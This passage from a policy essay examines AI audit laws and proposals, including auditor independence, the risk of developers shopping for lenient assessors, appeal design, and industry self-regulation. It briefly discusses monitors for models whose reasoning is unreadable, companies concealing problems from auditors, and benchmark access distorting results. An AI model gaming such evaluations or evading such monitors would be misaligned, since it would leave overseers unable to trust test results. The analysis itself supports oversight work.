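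A companion law, AB 1405, regulates the auditors. From 1 January 2029, auditors must join a public register before selling audits of the AI controls that companies need to comply with state law. The text in CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026) bars auditors from checking their own work and from negotiating for a job with a company while they are auditing it. They also can't assign anyone to an audit who, in the past 12 months, worked for the company in a responsible role on the matter being audited. Lawmakers dropped a provision in an earlier draft that would have barred auditors from joining the company for 12 months after the audit.

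AB 1405 requires auditors to follow "widely recognized industry standards" that suit the system, to the extent that such standards are available. If none suits a novel method such as a looped model, the auditor is free to try something else. But a cautious auditor may prefer a recognised standard that fits badly, because that choice is easier to defend if something goes wrong.

The auditor's report must describe any important gaps in the evidence or access, but the report goes to the audited company, which may have little reason to publish it. An auditor who faces removal from the register gets written notice and a chance to contest the decision, but neither law gives a developer a similar right when an auditor rejects its method.

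For now, the two laws mainly prepare for audits that later laws might require. Justine Gluck of the Future of Privacy Forum told MLex (2026) that she expects 2027 to be "the year of the AI audit".

### Compulsory audits in Illinois

In July 2026, Illinois signed into law SB 315, which requires large developers of the most advanced models to hire an independent third party every year to audit their compliance (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026, *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*). The law firm Latham & Watkins (2026) gives the start date of the audits as January 2028, a year before California's register has to open.

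SB 315 creates the guaranteed demand that a regulatory market needs, but developers write much of what the auditors will check. According to the summary in LegiScan's *IL SB0315* (2026), each developer publishes its own framework for catastrophic risks and updates it annually. An auditor can establish whether a company kept its promises, but may have little say over whether those promises were adequate. Developers therefore still decide when many of the criteria change. However, SB 315 includes rules on auditors' access and on publishing results, so outsiders should at least learn more than they do now.

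### A self-regulator for the AI industry

On 14 July 2026, Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, proposed an American standards body for the most advanced models. He modelled it on the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), a private, industry-funded organisation that polices stockbrokers under the supervision of a federal agency, the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC). Companies would at first share their models with the new body voluntarily, up to 30 days before release, according to Axios' *Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis calls for U.S.-led global AI watchdog* (2026). Hassabis hoped the body would be operating before the end of the year.

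The idea quickly gained supporters, including Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella (Fortune, 2026). Within three days, Bloomberg reported that the White House was reviewing a proposal based on the same model, according to Nguyen, Tabassi and Duffy. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wanted something stronger, which Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) describes as a federal agency, similar to the FAA, with the power to block a release from its first day.

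Anthropic, OpenAI and Google began to discuss creating their own AI standards body. The Information's *Anthropic, OpenAI, Google Quietly Discussed an AI Safety Standards Body* reports that the talks started before 12 September, when Amodei publicly called for companies to coordinate. Meta's Mark Zuckerberg reportedly advised President Trump against the idea (Gold, 2026, *Top AI companies have discussed creating their own standards body*). OpenAI confirmed on 15 September that it was working with the other two companies, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body* (2026). By the end of the month, the planned body was called the Standards Authority for Frontier AI (Stan, 2026, *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI*).

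By early December, none of the three companies appears to have announced that the authority was operating. Several bills in Congress would require independent audits, but in late November Tam wrote in *United States* that none had become law.

The companies have made faster progress on the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a voluntary agreement on internal controls. On 3 December, the White House announced that SpaceX, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and Anthropic had agreed to hire external auditors by the end of the month. The companies also promised minimum standards for their internal controls by 31 January 2027, according to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026). The auditors, hired by the companies they audit, may therefore start work a month before the minimum standards are agreed.

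Comparing a voluntary AI authority to FINRA makes it look stronger than it would be. Most American brokers who deal with the public have to join FINRA, and the SEC generally has to approve its rules. A company that lost a vote in a voluntary AI authority could leave, and no federal agency yet has the SEC's role for AI. The authority would be strong on knowledge and probably on speed, but weak on independence.

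An authority made up of AI companies could put new methods from non-members at a disadvantage. Suppose all its members build models that reason in text, and a smaller company invents a looped model with a reliable monitor. The members might vote for a criterion that requires readable reasoning because they distrust the monitor, or because the criterion keeps out a competitor. Outsiders couldn't easily tell which. Holland & Knight's *AI Pacing Agreements* warns that agreements between AI companies to slow development could break American competition law, and that existing legal protections cover them only partly. An authority that only published tests would probably face less legal risk, but a test that excluded a competitor could well lead to a lawsuit.

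### A standing board for audit standards

Manheim, Martin and colleagues (2025) argue in *The necessity of AI audit standards boards* that a permanent, independent board should keep revising the standards for AI audits. They think industry-led standards lack credibility and regulation often becomes a static barrier. They also think fixed standards can do active harm, because different organisations publish inconsistent ones, so none becomes the norm, and each soon goes out of date.

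They give ChatGPT as an example. Within about a year of its launch in 2022, it had a new underlying model and could interpret and create images, so an audit standard written for the original product would have missed much of what it could do. Text-only language models also seemed unable to carry out long projects until early 2023, when programs such as AutoGPT linked several copies of a model together to pursue plans with many steps. The model had not changed, but an earlier audit of it would not have covered this use.

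The board would examine how companies develop their models as well as the finished products, and would keep consulting the people affected. Manheim and colleagues point out that accounting, aviation, nuclear power and medicine have independent bodies that maintain standards. These examples show that such bodies can work, but they don't establish that such bodies act quickly.

Accounting gives some reason to doubt that a dedicated board would update its criteria quickly. The United States created the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB) in 2002, after the Enron scandal. In 2003, the PCAOB adopted the profession's existing auditing standards as a temporary measure, and many were still in force 20 years later. An AI board that replaced its standards as slowly would be little better than a slow committee.

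Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier AI Auditing*, still recommend a body like the PCAOB to audit the auditors. The body could withdraw bad auditors' accreditation, and the government would give final approval to its standards. They also want it to innovate as quickly as the private sector. To do that, it will need permanent technical staff and a deadline for responding to claims that a test no longer works.

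With those, a board seems best placed to decide whether a test measures what it should. But it should not decide how much risk the public ought to accept, because technical knowledge cannot settle that question and voters can't remove the board's members if they disagree with the answer.

### When assessors work for the companies they assess

Whoever writes the tests, private assessors will probably do much of the testing, and the developers will usually pay them. Suppose an assessor makes a profit of $2 million a year from one developer and expects to keep the contract for five more years. If the assessor fails the developer's new model, there is a 50 per cent chance that the developer will hire somebody else, so the assessor's expected loss is $5 million.

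In a hypothetical case, an assessor that passes an unsafe model has a 2 per cent chance of being linked to the harm and losing a licence worth $100 million. The expected loss is only $2 million, so an assessor that cared only about money would pass the model. Honest assessors will often resist this temptation, but developers can choose who gets the work, so lenient assessors may grow fastest.

Some of the best evidence that this happens comes from credit rating agencies, which judge how likely borrowers are to repay their bonds. Moody's began charging borrowers for ratings in 1970, while Standard & Poor's continued to charge investors until 1974. In a 2012 study, John Jiang, Mary Stanford and Yuan Xie compared the two agencies' ratings of the same bonds. Standard & Poor's gave lower ratings than Moody's while investors were paying it, but its ratings rose to match Moody's once borrowers paid.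 Because both agencies rated the same bonds, differences in bond quality can't easily explain the gap.

Competition seems to have made credit ratings worse. Bo Becker and Todd Milbourn found in 2011 that as a third agency, Fitch, gained business, the two established agencies gave higher ratings that predicted default less accurately. This is a correlation, but it is worrying for regulatory markets, which rely on competition between assessors. Under Hadfield and Clark's proposal, the government would supervise the private regulators and could withdraw their licences. Supervisors would have to catch leniency before the harm appeared.

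There is less evidence about AI evaluators, and nobody seems to have measured whether those who depend on AI companies are more lenient. But the companies have clear opportunities to pressure them. Brundage and colleagues report that companies usually give evaluators access to private information through individual contracts, whose terms the public rarely sees. The company can strongly influence when the evaluation happens, what it covers and what gets published.

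Manheim and colleagues mention that OpenAI secretly had access to the questions in Epoch AI's FrontierMath benchmark and to many of the answers. They point out that such access can distort the results even if a company never trains on the questions. For example, the company can choose between versions of a model with the test in mind. The arrangement doesn't show that Epoch AI favoured OpenAI, but users of the benchmark should have known about it.

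### What auditors need to see

An assessor can also be too lenient because a company hides the problem. Brundage and colleagues want auditors to have secure access to a model's internals, its training process, and records of how the company uses computing power and makes decisions. They also want auditors to interview staff. A few members of the audit team could view the most sensitive material on the company's premises under a confidentiality agreement.

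One auditing proposal defines four levels of assurance. The first is the best of current practice. The second, its recommended near-term goal for the leading companies, uses more private information and relies less on what the company tells the auditor. Auditors could rule out serious deception by the company only at the highest level, and the top two levels are not yet technically or organisationally possible, so even a good audit today depends partly on the company's honesty.

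To keep auditors independent, Brundage and colleagues recommend that auditors disclose their financial relationships, that standard contracts prevent companies from shopping for a favourable auditor, and that there be a waiting period for anyone moving between a company and its auditor in either direction. AB 1405 has one only for people moving from the company to the auditor. The paper also recommends that auditors define their own measures and criteria instead of checking the ones a company has picked. Some of the co-authors work for organisations that evaluate AI, which would benefit from more demand for audits, but most of these recommendations would make their own work harder.

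Amodei has proposed giving groups such as METR continuous access to a company, much like that of its employees. Embedded evaluators could notice a change in training that an annual auditor would learn about months later. But they might also come to share the assumptions of the people they work beside.

### Assigned assessors, appeals and independent seats

If someone other than the developer chose the assessor, the assessor would no longer lose a client by honestly reporting a failure. A two-year experiment on pollution audits in the Indian state of Gujarat suggests that this can work. Esther Duflo, Michael Greenstone, Rohini Pande and Nicholas Ryan reported in 2013 that auditors hired by factories usually recorded pollution just below the legal limit when the true level was typically higher. The researchers randomly chose a group of factories, assigned auditors to them at random, paid the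 auditors a fixed fee from a central fund and rechecked some of their readings. These auditors were about 80 per cent less likely to report a factory as compliant when it was not, and the factories reduced their pollution.

The experiment changed several things at once, so it can't show how much the assignment alone achieved. A pollution reading is also easier to recheck than a judgment about a new kind of AI model. An AI scheme would need to draw its assessors from people who understand the method, and for looped models there may be very few of them.

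Assigned assessors might also become too strict. If they are blamed for passing unsafe methods but hear nothing about the sound ones they reject, they may find it easiest to reject anything unfamiliar. Assessors who compete for clients at least have a reason to work out how to test a new method. Assigning assessors removes that incentive, so the scheme needs another way to correct false rejections.

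One way is to make assessors publish their reasons. If an assessor explains that a monitor failed because it was tested on too few kinds of deception, other developers learn what evidence to collect, which they couldn't learn from a bare "fail". Some details would have to stay secret because they would help attackers or reveal trade secrets. SB 813 sensibly requires verification organisations that remove information from their reports to the state to describe what kind of information they removed and why. A similar rule could apply to individual rejections.

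Developers should also be able to appeal to people who did not make the original decision, but a badly designed appeal process would let more unsafe methods through. In the earlier example of a test with a pass mark of 80, assessors rejected 30 sound methods and 95 unsafe ones. Suppose that all 125 developers appeal, and a panel decides correctly 90 per cent of the time. It would admit 27 of the sound methods but also nine or ten of the unsafe ones, raising the total number of unsafe methods admitted from 5 to 14 or 15.

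The panel could limit the damage by hearing only appeals that present new evidence or identify a specific fault in the test. Outsiders should also be able to challenge approvals. Otherwise the people an unsafe method might harm will have no way to bring a case, and the panel will correct only the mistakes that hurt developers.

Independent researchers would be the outsiders most likely to spot such mistakes, and they could also help write the tests. SB 813 requires the state's working groups to include engineers from competing AI companies and AI safety experts. It doesn't require the safety experts to be independent, so they could all work for AI companies too. Reserving seats for independent researchers would fix this, but the state would probably have to pay for their time, while companies can easily pay their own staff to take part. Academics also have interests, so a researcher who spent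 ten years developing a monitor for looped models should explain it to the working group and then leave the room while the others decide whether to accept it.
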